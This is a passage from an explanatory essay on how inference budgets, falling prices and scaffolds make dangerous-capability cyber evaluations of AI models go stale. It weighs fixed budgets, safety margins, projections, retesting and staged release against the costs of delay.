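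The MIRI analysis is weakest on the tasks that matter most for security. Its figure of 1.4 orders of magnitude comes from GPQA Diamond, where models with less training needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% and those with ten times as much training needed 111,300. That is a ratio of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, so inference may be a slightly better substitute for training than the 1.4 figure implies. The token counts also seem to cover all 198 questions, so the larger count would be only about 8,000 tokens per question. The other benchmarks behind the plateau finding were also question sets, and the analysis left out repeated attempts. By contrast, AISI's cyber curves were still rising at 50 million tokens or more per run.

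Changing the law to count inference compute would be awkward. Ord notes that training thresholds regulate dangerous objects, while a threshold that included inference would depend on what each user does. He suggests adding a lower training threshold for models trained further to benefit from heavy inference. This would cover a model like R1, but make the rule more complicated and less clear-cut.

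### How quickly a safety test goes out of date

Caparelli Piochi uses the term "evaluation staleness" for a related problem, in which a developer tests a model at one inference budget and people later run it at a higher one. Falling prices make this problem more likely. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis' main index fell about 73-fold a year, though the rate varies greatly with the score. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a yearly fall of 5-fold to 10-fold on other benchmarks. An attack that costs $10 million today would cost $10,000 in about 19 months at the faster rate and in three to four years at the slower rates.

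But most of that decline comes from newer models that do the same work for less money, and a careful developer would test each of them before release. For a model that has already passed its tests, cuts in its own price and improvements in scaffolds matter more. Both can be large, as with the price cut for o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol's jump on ARC-AGI-3 with extra memory features. A test of an old model can therefore go out of date even if the model doesn't change, though usually more slowly than the price trend suggests.

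### Four ways to set the rule

**A fixed high budget** is the simplest option. Regulators could require, for example, ten attempts at 100 million tokens each for every serious cyber task. AISI's runs with Opus 4.6 cost 80 cents per million tokens. At that price, the ten attempts would cost about $800 per task, or about $8,000 with a billion tokens per attempt. Time may be a bigger constraint, since one MirrorCode run took 19 days. A common budget would stop developers from choosing a budget that makes their model look safe. But Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, so any number chosen now may soon be too low. A budget set in dollars would at least buy more tokens as prices fell.

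**A safety margin** allows for budgets that nobody has tested. Google DeepMind already uses one to allow for progress between tests. Its "alert thresholds" are meant to flag a model before it becomes dangerous. A similar margin could cover compute. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it scores 80% on some benchmark, the evaluators test with 10 million tokens, and the attackers they worry about can use 1 billion. If scores rise by about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens, the alert threshold should be 60%.

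The invented model from earlier sections scores 65% with 10 million tokens, so it would set off the alarm. If its curve keeps rising at the same rate, it will reach 85% with 1 billion tokens, and the alarm will have been justified. If the curve flattens at 66%, the developer will have delayed a safe model. A larger margin catches more dangerous models but also delays more safe ones.

Developers could use **a projection with stated uncertainty** to set the margin for each model. They would release a model without extra safeguards only if the upper end of the projected range stayed below the danger threshold. Forecasts have so far worked only over modest increases in compute, so a realistic range for a state-sized budget would be very wide. For now, this option would often lead to the same decision as a large margin.

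Retesting after release can reveal errors in the original test and account for better scaffolds, lower prices and updates to the model. Mythos Preview at first failed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system, but a later version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. If a retest goes badly, a company that hosts its model can add safeguards or restrict access. Developers can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so open-weight models need a larger safety margin before release.

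### False reassurance and needless delay

Suppose a model has stayed below the danger line in every test, and $q$ is the chance that it would cross the line with an attacker's budget. Let $H$ be the expected harm from releasing such a model without extra safeguards, and $D$ the cost of a delay long enough to prevent that harm. The delay is worthwhile if

$$qH > D$$

OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the damage would be $200 billion and releasing a dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing it, $H$ is $2 billion. A delay that costs $100 million is then worthwhile whenever $q$ is above 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer might reasonably delay a model that is probably safe, and why it makes sense to run larger tests first, since even $8,000 per task is tiny compared with the cost of either kind of mistake.

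OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how a developer can act before a final result. On August 10, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, and had paused any work on it that didn't meet stricter security rules. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion before applying the stricter rules, it would have handled a Critical model under weaker ones for three weeks.

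Caution also has drawbacks. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's stricter requirements slow releases, and says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Some sceptics thought Anthropic had overstated the danger of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their argument that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. If they are right, restricting Mythos Preview kept it from people who could have used it to repair software, without denying attackers much.

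A staged release can reduce both the harm from delay and the harm from releasing an unsafe model. Google has aimed Gemini 4 Carbon mainly at cybersecurity professionals and developers with demanding technical work while it continues to evaluate the model's safeguards. Before the model reaches everyone, defenders can start fixing flaws and the company can run longer tests. If those tests find a danger, fewer people will be in a position to misuse the model, and Google will have fewer users to remove.
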